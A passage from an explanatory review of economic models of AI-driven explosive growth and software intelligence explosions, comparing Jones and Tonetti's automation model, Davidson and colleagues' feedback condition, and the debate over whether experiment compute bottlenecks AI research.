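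At the slower pace, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. At the faster pace, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one case, machines eventually take over every task. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and growth ultimately falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume, based on introspection, that people get better at their work. In the slower version, the two cases barely differ for 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of data whether an explosion is coming.

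Their results have changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines' and people's improvement at 5 points or more, but in March they put it at 3. At a talk in February they presented a delay of about 75 years before explosive growth, according to a summary by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In slides he showed in May, Jones renamed the faster version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. The slower version barely changed.

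#### How much depends on σ

Growth can explode in this model even though σ is far below 1, because the set of human tasks keeps shrinking. Whitfill and Wu's stricter condition, φ > 1, applies when one input stays fixed and necessary forever. Here the corresponding condition is that a number Φ, which measures the total strength of the feedback, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti show that we can approximate it from the data:

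Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)]/g

where h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and g is the growth rate of total output. For private business, h is 0.5 percent, x is 1.7 percent and g is 3 percent (2 percent per person plus 1 percent population growth). That makes Φ about 0.98 when σ is 0.3. Their exact formula gives 0.95, so growth accelerates slowly toward a high but finite rate.

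The result is therefore close to the borderline. If the other inputs stay the same, Φ falls to 0.88 when σ is 0.2, reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32, and rises to 1.3 when σ is 0.5. Young's estimates, taken at face value, would turn the slower version into an explosive one. But with Φ = 1.3 and growth of 2 percent, the explosion would take about 170 years according to the draft's rough formula, 1/((Φ − 1)·g), where g is now growth per person. The wait would probably be longer, because the same formula gives 23 years for the computer-industry version, while the full simulation takes about 40.

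Whether growth explodes this century depends much more on the pace of automation, x, than on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. With σ still at 0.3, raising x from 1.7 percent to 4 percent, roughly the computer industry's rate, brings Φ to about 2 and produces infinite income within a few decades.

### The dispute over the last tasks

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes the pace. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old building and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In the blogger's view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another, and data series that end between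 2017 and 2023 would barely show the effect.

If that is right, σ between human and machine tasks does stop mattering, as the blogger says, because no human tasks remain as weak links. But the blogger also predicts that other weak links, such as energy, will limit growth after 2030. How tightly energy limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else, so σ still matters, but for a different pair of inputs. The evidence for the 2030 date is also stronger for office work than for electrical work. The blogger relies on a graph from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The blogger asserts that the pattern extends to physical tasks and cites two papers on robot dexterity in support.

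Jones's May slides give two historical examples on the other side. Self-driving cars were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Both examples show that the last tasks in an occupation can take much longer to automate than the first. They can't refute the claim that general-purpose AI has broken this pattern, because both began with systems built for a single purpose.

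In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects to the structure of the model. Responding to an earlier draft, in which output was only about 4 percent above trend by 2040, Coey points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Ideas form a single stock that improves every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the most expensive bottleneck would attract the most research, so the last tasks might be automated faster than the pattern implies. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third way to do a task, alongside people and ordinary capital.

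Both changes would speed up automation without altering σ. Digital workers add less than they seem to, because the model's machines are already perfect substitutes for people at any task the machines can do. Their effect depends on whether they can do tasks that machines can't, or whether their number grows faster than other capital.

Coey also points out that many people use AI to do their own tasks better, which is harder to fit into the model. In the model, better computers make the computers' tasks cheaper but don't help people with theirs. If an electrician with an AI assistant can rewire a building in half the time, the weak link gets stronger. People would then improve at a higher rate than the assumed 0.5 percent, perhaps much higher, and output could grow faster even if people kept some tasks forever.

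The March draft came out 18 days after Coey's post and does not mention it. The computer-industry version partly answers Coey's complaint by showing what happens when AI breaks with the past, but it does this by making all machines improve faster. The draft still has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI research in the model cannot speed itself up while other technology stays the same. Coey had also complained about this.

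Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between automated and human tasks, which rules out a ceiling. They find that bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth if automation advanced fast enough.

### An AI company's own research

Suppose someone applied the static formula to an AI company anyway, and AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for 90 percent of its research costs. Research effort would rise 2.7-fold with σ at 0.3 and tenfold with σ at 0.5. If the costs were all salaries and the whole staff could move to the remaining tenth of the work, research effort could rise 27-fold even with σ at 0.3. The size of the increase therefore depends on the research-task elasticity and on how easily staff can move between tasks, and the paper contains no evidence on either. An AI company's research also involves more programming and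 less manual work than the economy as a whole, which affects the share of tasks that can be automated.

The larger omission is experiment compute. An AI company spends research money on chips to run experiments as well as on salaries, and Whitfill and Wu's model treats those chips as a separate input. Jones and Tonetti include computers in the general capital stock, which grows as the economy invests. Their model doesn't represent a company with a fixed number of chips and a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, so it can neither produce a software intelligence explosion nor rule one out.

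With a compute elasticity of 0.3, automating all of a company's research labor would raise research effort by at most 35 percent if experiments made up half of its research costs and the number of experiments stayed fixed. Jones and Tonetti don't draw that conclusion, and their evidence wouldn't support it. The upper-bound argument doesn't apply to experiments and the researchers who design them, because a company can't use researchers in place of scarce chips to run an experiment.

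## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on feedback between sectors (2026)

In a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Tom Davidson of Forethought and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled the feedback that Jones and Tonetti leave out, in which better AI software speeds up AI research ahead of everything else. In the main version of the model, growth becomes explosive once AI takes over only 13 percent of tasks in every sector.

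That result depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 between human and AI labor. This value is a simplification that goes back to Zeira's 1998 model, not an estimate. When Davidson and colleagues allow a lower elasticity, the 13 percent threshold disappears, and the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over further tasks.

### The feedback loops

Labor in the model has four uses: producing goods and services, software research, hardware research, and general research that improves technology in the rest of the economy. For each use, a Cobb–Douglas function combines human and AI labor, and the exponent on AI labor, f, is the share of labor's tasks that AI does. AI labor is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software they run.

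Suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, total labor there rises by 0.2 percent. The returns to research, r, are the percentage by which a technology eventually improves after a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort (λ/(1 − φ) in the notation of the first section). For hardware, r is 5, so the 0.2 percent increase in labor eventually improves chips by 1 percent. That adds another 1 percent to AI labor, just enough to keep the loop going.

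Software research works the same way, since better software lets the same chips support more AI workers. Higher output is a third route, because a richer economy buys more chips. General research raises output by making all production more efficient, and part of the gain is invested in capital, which raises output again. If capital earns a share α of output, these rounds multiply the original gain by 1/(1 − α). The same multiplier applies to AI labor in production, but labor earns only a share 1 − α of output, so the two factors cancel.

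Growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in AI labor leads, through all these loops together, to a further increase of more than 1 percent:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α) > 1

The subscripts stand for output (Y), software (S), hardware (H) and general technology (A). In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues restate the condition in terms of money, saying that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

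They draw on estimates of the returns to research by Bloom and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues, which are about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology. Labor's share of output, 1 − α, is 0.6.

| Where AI does tasks | Sum if AI does all of them | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services only | 1 | Borderline even at 100% |
| Software research only | About 1 | Borderline even at 100% |
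| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| General research only | 0.53 | Impossible |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. Under this condition, automating a task in hardware research contributes five times as much to explosive growth as automating one in production. The column's figure is about ten times, which is closer to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

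The effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. When AI does 5 percent of tasks in every sector, the sum is 0.38, so each increase in AI labor leads to another 0.38 times as large, and together they add up to 1.6 times the original increase. The total is 4 times the original increase at 10 percent automation and 10 times at 12 percent. At about 13.3 percent, the increases no longer add up to a finite total. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would double long-run growth.

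### The six-year scenario

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this scenario is

1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53) ≈ 1.33

Software research alone brings it to the borderline. The 5 percent elsewhere pushes it over, and hardware research supplies three-quarters of that push.

The condition does not determine when an explosion would happen. For example, AI could do all the research in two fields, A and B, that both have an r of 1.2. In field A, λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, so their sum exceeds 1 by 0.1. In field B, λ is 0.12 and φ is 0.9, so their sum exceeds 1 by only 0.02. If both technologies initially improve by 50 percent a year, the formula from the first section puts the explosion 20 years away in field A and 100 years away in field B. The column also warns that an economy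 just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. The six-year figure therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions about recent AI progress as well as on the sum.

Mistakes about the returns to research, r, would change the thresholds only moderately, and much less than changing the elasticity would. If r were 2 for hardware instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 22 percent. If r were 0.6 for software instead of 1, full software automation would need about 6 percent automation elsewhere instead of almost none.

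### What an elasticity of 1 contributes

With σ at 1, each tenfold increase in AI labor raises total research labor by the same percentage, however abundant AI labor already is. If AI does 13 percent of research tasks, that percentage is 35. With any lower elasticity, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and total research labor approaches a ceiling. The table shows total research labor as a multiple of its starting level when AI labor initially accounts for 13 percent of labor costs and the number of people stays fixed.

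| σ | AI labor × 10 | AI labor × 1,000 | AI labor × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 6.0 | none |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The feedback condition still works when σ is below 1 if we replace each f with AI's current share of labor costs in that sector. That share is constant when σ is 1, but when σ is lower it falls as AI labor becomes abundant, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening".

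Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI initially accounts for half of labor costs in every sector. The sum starts at 3.8, far above the threshold of 1. It falls to 1 by the time AI labor has grown 6.5-fold, and to below 0.1 after a hundredfold increase. Higher returns to research would only delay this decline, because AI's share approaches zero and eventually offsets any fixed return. So when σ is below 1, no fixed level of partial automation can produce an explosion, whether AI does 13 percent of the tasks or 90 percent.

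A sector that AI automates completely is an exception, because it has no human tasks left to slow it down. In the six-year scenario, software research would still contribute about 1 to the sum. But with σ at 0.5, the other sectors' contribution would fall from 0.33 to 0.03 after a tenfold increase in AI labor. Whether growth exploded would then depend on whether the returns to software research were slightly above or slightly below 1, which hardly mattered when σ was 1.

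The computer data in Jones and Tonetti's paper count against σ = 1, at least for goods and services. If σ were 1, computers' share of income would equal the share of tasks they do, so the fall in their income share since 2000 would mean that they now do a smaller share of tasks. Neither paper has comparable data for research. Davidson and colleagues call bottlenecks "an important feature" of the economics of AI, and the column notes that the six-year scenario leaves them out.

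### How fast automation must advance

Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive with σ below 1 if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The tasks that people still do put a ceiling on total labor, and the ceiling rises whenever people hand some of those tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest. If extra AI labor helps automate more tasks, the ceiling can keep rising as AI labor grows.

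To see how fast this has to happen, let h be the share of tasks left to people. When AI labor is abundant, the human tasks alone limit total labor, which is then proportional to

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for automation's effect on labor productivity. If σ is 0.5, halving the number of human tasks raises the ceiling fourfold. The ceiling doubles because twice as many people work on each remaining task, and doubles again because there are fewer bottlenecks. If σ is 0.3, the same halving raises the ceiling 2.7-fold.

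Now let η be the percentage by which h falls each time AI labor grows by 1 percent. Total labor then rises by η/(1 − σ) percent, which takes the place of f in the original condition. Growth explodes if

[η_Y + η_S·r_S + η_H·r_H + η_A·r_A/(1 − α)]/(1 − σ) > 1

(This holds as long as η is below 1 − σ. If people hand over tasks any faster, AI labor becomes the limiting factor.) With the paper's returns to research and the same η in every sector, η must exceed about 0.13 × (1 − σ).

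When σ is 0.3, AI must take over at least 19 percent of the remaining human tasks with each tenfold increase in AI labor. The figure is 14 percent when σ is 0.5 and 3 percent when σ is 0.9. A lower elasticity makes the requirement stricter but doesn't rule out an explosion.

According to figures in the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If AI labor grew at that rate and σ were 0.3, people would have to hand over about 19 percent of their remaining tasks to AI every year, in research and throughout the economy. The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations starts at 4 percent a year.

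The pace of automation would also have to keep rising, because AI labor can grow explosively only if automation does. If people handed over a constant percentage of their remaining tasks each year, growth would settle at a steady rate. The table gives this steady growth rate for output, assuming the paper's returns to research and no population growth.

| σ | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 4% a year | 20% a year |
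|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 12% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 8.7% | 20% | 102% |

### Elasticity or speed

Much of the apparent disagreement with Jones and Tonetti comes from comparing results for different elasticities. The 13 percent threshold and the six-year scenario both require σ = 1. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the gains from the same partial automation would soon reach a limit. Jones and Tonetti's static calculations, such as the 18 percent gain they report from automating a third of GDP, depend just as heavily on a low σ, because at σ = 1 infinite productivity in those tasks would make output infinite.

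Once both sides allow automation to continue, they agree on more. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation can explode too, even with σ at 0.3. They mainly disagree about how quickly people will hand over the tasks they still do. In the table above, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth by 40 percent, while raising the pace of automation from 1.7 to 4 percent more than doubles it. A better estimate of σ would therefore settle whether partial automation is enough by itself, but not how long it will last.

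Davidson and colleagues argue that economists can observe the labor share, the returns to research and the automated share of tasks, which are the only quantities the original condition depends on. With bottlenecks, the condition also depends on η, which describes how automation responds to more AI labor and can't be inferred from today's automated share. Jones and Tonetti's historical data on the pace of automation cover machines of every kind, so they don't establish the elasticity between research tasks or how fast AI labs will automate those tasks.

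### What the model merges

Like Jones and Tonetti, Davidson and colleagues use the same elasticity for goods and for research, so the economy elasticity and the research-task elasticity are both 1 in the main version. Lowering them separately shows that the research-task elasticity matters more. If only the economy elasticity is below 1, the production term fades and the threshold for equal automation rises just from 13 to about 15 percent. If only the research-task elasticity is below 1, all three research terms fade, and no partial automation of any sector is enough.

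The 13 percent threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the research-task elasticity, and barely on how easily AI can replace workers in shops, hospitals and factories. Barnett's evidence from remote work could not support the threshold even if σ were 10 in the wider economy.

The model also has no compute elasticity, meaning σ between research labor and experiments. More chips mean more AI workers, and research depends only on the amount of human and AI labor, so a shortage of experiments can't slow it down. This omission matters most for the six-year scenario, because software research contributes 1 of the 1.33 in its sum. If this σ were below 1 and experiments did not increase, that contribution would shrink toward zero, as it does in a sector where human labor is scarce.

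## A factory estimate applied to AI research: Epoch AI and Davidson (2025)

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues left experiments out of their 2026 model, but Davidson had already argued about them. In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote in a post for Epoch AI that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute for experiments. Davidson replied that April in a research note for Forethought. Neither side had a direct estimate of the compute elasticity, so they mostly disagreed about whether they could use an estimate for capital and labor in US factories instead.

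### The argument from other industries

Erdil and Barnett mainly wanted to show that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work, and they gave the intelligence explosion only a few paragraphs. In its favor, they first cited earlier work at Epoch AI suggesting that a self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they thought effort was probably not the only input, because AI research also needs data from experiments.

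As evidence, Erdil and Barnett pointed out that, of the software fields they had studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but they acknowledged that it can't show how far researchers could replace experiments. They also noted that programming libraries and coding assistants have automated much of the work in research without a dramatic acceleration. This is evidence about the research-task elasticity, but they said it isn't direct evidence about experiments.

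They knew of no good estimate of the compute elasticity. They reasoned that complements are common elsewhere in the economy, citing as one example an elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labor in US manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, a software-only acceleration would "fizzle out" before efficiency improved tenfold. They called all this evidence low-quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research, but concluded that people should treat a software intelligence explosion as unlikely by default.

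Borrowing an elasticity estimated for another pair of inputs is reasonable when no better estimate exists, but its weight should depend on what the original study measured.

### What the factory figure measures

Erdil and Barnett took 0.7 from a 2014 draft of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates the elasticity for US manufacturing at between 0.5 and 0.7. That estimate is built up from the plant-level estimates in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018).

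Raval used the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, together with wages in 722 commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market). Machinery costs roughly the same throughout the country, but wages vary. If furniture factories in high-wage cities use more machines per worker than similar factories in low-wage towns, the difference shows how readily machines replace workers.

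In 1987, plants in areas where wages were about 50 percent higher had a ratio of capital costs to labor costs about 20 percent lower. Since each worker cost 1.5 times as much, capital per worker was 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as high. The elasticity is therefore ln 1.2/ln 1.5, or about 0.45. Across census years, Raval's main estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. High wages might reflect unusual local technology, so Raval repeated the estimates using only wage differences that climate, geography or nationwide industry trends could explain, and got similar results.

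An industry can shift toward capital even if none of its plants does. Higher wages raise costs most at plants that rely on labor, and customers then buy more from plants that rely on machines. In simplified form, Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects like this:

industry elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × scale elasticity

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if every plant uses only capital or only labor. The scale elasticity measures how strongly business moves away from plants whose costs rise. In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1, the plant elasticity 0.43 and the scale elasticity 2.9, so

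0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 ≈ 0.68

Including shifts between industries, the elasticity for all manufacturing was 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007. Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 is at the top of the published range, so it favors an explosion. A value of 0.5 would strengthen the argument for a compute bottleneck.

### From 0.7 to a cap on research speed

Davidson reconstructed the argument by putting cognitive labor and compute into a CES function with equal weights and treating its output as the speed of software progress. With ρ rounded to −0.4, progress could never exceed about six times today's speed (five without the rounding), no matter how many researchers there were. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

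The table gives the speed of progress, as a multiple of today's, when research labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Where the value comes from | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 100,000 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1.22 | Low end of economists' range | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | Epoch AI's example | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | Low end of Davidson's own range | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
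| 0.87 | −0.15 | High end of economists' range | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | about 100 |
| 1 | 0 | High end of Davidson's own range | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Erdil and Barnett made a claim about how far efficiency would improve before the acceleration ended, which is different from a cap on speed. Progress at five times today's speed could still improve efficiency a lot in a few years. Davidson was unsure how they got their figure, but we can come close to it by adding diminishing returns.

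Suppose AI labor grows in proportion to software efficiency. As in the previous section, progress accelerates only while labor's share of research costs, multiplied by the returns to research r, is above 1, and that share falls from its initial one-half as AI labor becomes abundant. The acceleration ends when efficiency has risen by a factor of

(r − 1)^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.7 and r is 3, that is a fivefold improvement, and it stays below tenfold for any r up to about 3.7. If r is 2 or less, progress doesn't accelerate at all. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that r is about 1 for software. Erdil and Barnett's claim therefore follows easily from σ = 0.7, provided compute has half the weight and experiments don't come to need less compute.

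### When someone reads σ as ρ

Davidson could use the economists' range only after it was converted from σ to ρ. In an online discussion of the intelligence explosion, a participant clarified that 0.45–0.87 was an estimate of σ, not ρ, and that the equivalent range for ρ was −1.22 to −0.15. The σ range matches the one in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies.

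Without the clarification, a reader could have mistaken the range for values of ρ and concluded that the inputs are substitutes rather than complements, since a ρ of 0.45 corresponds to a σ of 1.8 and a ρ of 0.87 to a σ of 7.7. The correct reading implies that a thousand times as much research labor makes progress 1.8 to 13 times as fast, while the mistaken one implies a speed-up of about 240 to 450 times, with no upper limit as labor grows.

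The mistake would also change the condition for explosive growth from φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible, to φ + λ > 1, which may well hold. A number between 0 and 1 could be either parameter, but a negative number can only be ρ, because cost-minimizing firms never use relatively more of an input when its price rises.

### Short-run and long-run elasticities

Davidson gives seven reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research, starting with those he considers least important. One is that elasticities are hard to measure. That is true, and the capital–labor estimates that Oberfield and Raval list go as high as 1.6.

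Davidson also argues that elasticities rise when there is more time to adjust. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, most of the new ones have no machines to use, but over the years engineers can design methods that suit a larger workforce. Davidson cites a 2003 hypothesis by Charles Jones that this is why the Cobb–Douglas function, with σ = 1, describes long-run growth well. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks, in which case the long-run elasticity would apply almost immediately.

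The elasticity rises when plants have more time to adjust, but the factory estimate already reflects much of that adjustment. Wage differences between US localities are very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so plants had years to adapt. Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants over time and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. The long-run figure is much higher but still implies strong complements. Knoblach and colleagues also describe 0.45–0.87 as a long-run range and reject the Cobb–Douglas function. Davidson's suggestion that most published estimates look only about a year ahead doesn't fit either source.

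The wage comparison and the plant histories don't fully capture technology that people invent because labor has become expensive, since all US plants can buy the same machines, whatever the local wage. Oberfield and Raval show that if higher wages also influence what people invent, the long-run elasticity lies between their baseline and 1. This supports Davidson's view that 0.7 is too low for the long run, but it doesn't support a value above 1.

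Reorganizing AI research within weeks is a stronger assumption. Someone would have to invent research methods that need less compute and then test them, which may itself require experiments. As a toy example, Davidson imagines unlimited AI researchers doing all of an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that labor replaces compute completely. He grants that this isn't feasible. With a fixed stock of chips, it would also use more compute than it saved, because an AI researcher uses far more computing power to multiply two numbers than a chip needs to multiply them directly.

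### Bigger changes and smarter researchers

Davidson's objection to extrapolation is much stronger. He writes that the studies behind these estimates often cover settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by many powers of ten. The variation that identifies σ in Raval's data is even smaller, since a 50 percent difference in wages went with only a 20 percent difference in capital per worker. Plants within an industry differ far more, and in the median industry the ratio of capital costs to labor costs is 5.7 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. But Raval attributes persistent differences of this kind largely to technology, so they aren't evidence of how a plant would respond to a large change in wages.

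*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contains a similar warning about growth models, which economists have checked mostly against growth of a few percent a year. Extrapolating to input ratios far from those in the data justifies a wider range around 0.7 in both directions, rather than a higher σ. The elasticity could fall as labor becomes abundant, as it does in the electrician example in the section on Barnett.

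Davidson also argues that factory data measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI would also supply smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers who compared a company where every researcher is as good as the median employee with one where every researcher is as good as the best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast in the second company. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, even infinitely many median researchers would give only a fivefold speed-up, so if the guess is right, something in that calculation is wrong. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the error need not be in σ.

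A brilliant researcher may learn twice as much from each hour of computing. In the formula, that is equivalent to doubling compute, which doubles the cap without changing the elasticity. Davidson instead raises ρ, which would make labor a better substitute for experiments at every input ratio. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If better researchers mainly make experiments more informative, the factory elasticity could be right and progress could still far exceed the cap of five.

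### Cheaper experiments

Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models it tests are no more capable than before. The argument for a cap depends on an essential input staying fixed, but Davidson points out that the number of experiments would grow.

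He suggests either raising ρ or keeping ρ and counting experiments instead of compute. Counting experiments is the better choice, and it matters more than any plausible increase in ρ. Let E be the number of experiments and L the amount of research labor. If better algorithms multiply both by A, then constant returns to scale imply

F(A·E, A·L) = A·F(E, L)

Research effort grows in proportion to A whatever the elasticity is, because both inputs grow at the same rate. It has no cap even at σ = 0.3, and growth explodes if φ + λ is above 1.

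A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. If a useful experiment takes 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at once, however efficient its algorithms become. The number of useful experiments is then fixed, so the cap still applies.

Davidson has two answers to this. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Davidson argues that this should have slowed algorithmic progress if such experiments were a bottleneck, but sees no slowdown.

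The historical answer is weaker than it looks because it counts experiments worldwide. A company that spends a hundred times as much on its largest training run can also increase its spending on tests by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments inside a leading company may not have fallen. Research staffs also grew, which could have made up for some lost experiments, though not for many if researchers and experiments are strong complements.

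There is also evidence that extrapolating from small experiments is difficult. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The transformer, the design behind most language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Someone who had tested it only on tiny models might have passed it over. This supports the skeptic about past discoveries, but better researchers might still notice that an advantage grows as small models get larger, and use that trend to predict the result at full size.

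### Caps that look too low

Davidson also works backward from the cap on research speed to ρ. He considers a cap below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because a company with unlimited cognitive labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make all its software more efficient. A washing machine factory has much less to gain from such improvements. With equal weights, a cap of at least 10 requires ρ to be above −0.3, and a cap of at least 30 requires ρ above about −0.2.

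These thresholds depend on both the weights and Davidson's intuition. The table shows how they change with experiments' initial share of research costs.

| Experiments' share of costs | Cap at σ = 0.7 | σ needed for a cap of 10 | σ needed for a cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 13 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| One-half | 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Two-thirds | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

If experiments account for a third of costs, the factory elasticity of 0.7 is compatible with research going 13 times as fast. If they account for two-thirds, Davidson's intuition requires an elasticity closer to 1 than the one he suggests.

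The reasoning also starts from a belief about how fast research could go, so the resulting σ isn't independent evidence about speed. Davidson consulted AI researchers about what abundant labor could achieve, and their judgment is more relevant than data on washing machines. But he accepts that a skeptic could reasonably insist that the maximum speed is low.

The reason Davidson lists last, and so apparently considers most important, is that a company needs only one of several routes to better AI to work. One route may depend heavily on large experiments, while another relies on better software around existing models or on AI systems that generate training data. The company would choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labor.

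Oberfield and Raval's formula includes a similar effect, because customers buy more from machine-heavy plants when wages rise. The effect is modest in manufacturing, where plants use fairly similar proportions of capital and labor. It could be much larger in AI research if the routes differ more in how much compute they need and if progress on one can replace progress on another. But if every route needs some experiments that labor can't replace, having many routes raises the cap without removing it.

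### Davidson's estimate of 10 to 40 percent

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1. Just over a week earlier, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had assumed a ρ of 0, which he now thinks is probably a bit too high. His new range overlaps with the top of the range economists have measured.

He writes that the exact value within that range makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This is right for a tenfold increase, which makes progress 2.8 times as fast at the low end and 3.2 times as fast at the high end. But a thousandfold increase makes progress 10 times as fast at the low end and 32 times as fast at the high end, and that threefold difference could decide whether people have one year or three to respond.

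Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. At Erdil and Barnett's rate of three- to fourfold a year, that much software progress would normally take roughly eight to ten years. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the fivefold cap on the speedup rules out such an explosion. With ρ at −0.2, research labor would have to average between 350 and 1,000 times today's level, if ideas got no harder to find.

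His estimate is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's view that an explosion is unlikely by default, and Davidson wasn't sure they disagreed about the outcome. A clearer disagreement is about diminishing returns. Davidson believes that at ρ = 0 the returns to software research are comfortably high enough for an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the effective returns to a third of their value when compute is fixed. The returns are then below 1, so progress would slow even though an elasticity of 1 implies no cap.

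The same post proposes measuring the role of compute directly, for example by randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets. If adding researchers let teams with small budgets make nearly as much progress as teams with large ones, σ would be high. Such a trial would test the right inputs, researchers and compute, but like the factory data, it could cover only a small part of the range that an intelligence explosion would involve. Whitfill and Wu instead estimated the elasticity from AI companies' past choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether experiment compute is a strong enough complement to AI capabilities to hold back progress.

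## Whitfill and Wu's estimate from AI company data (2025)

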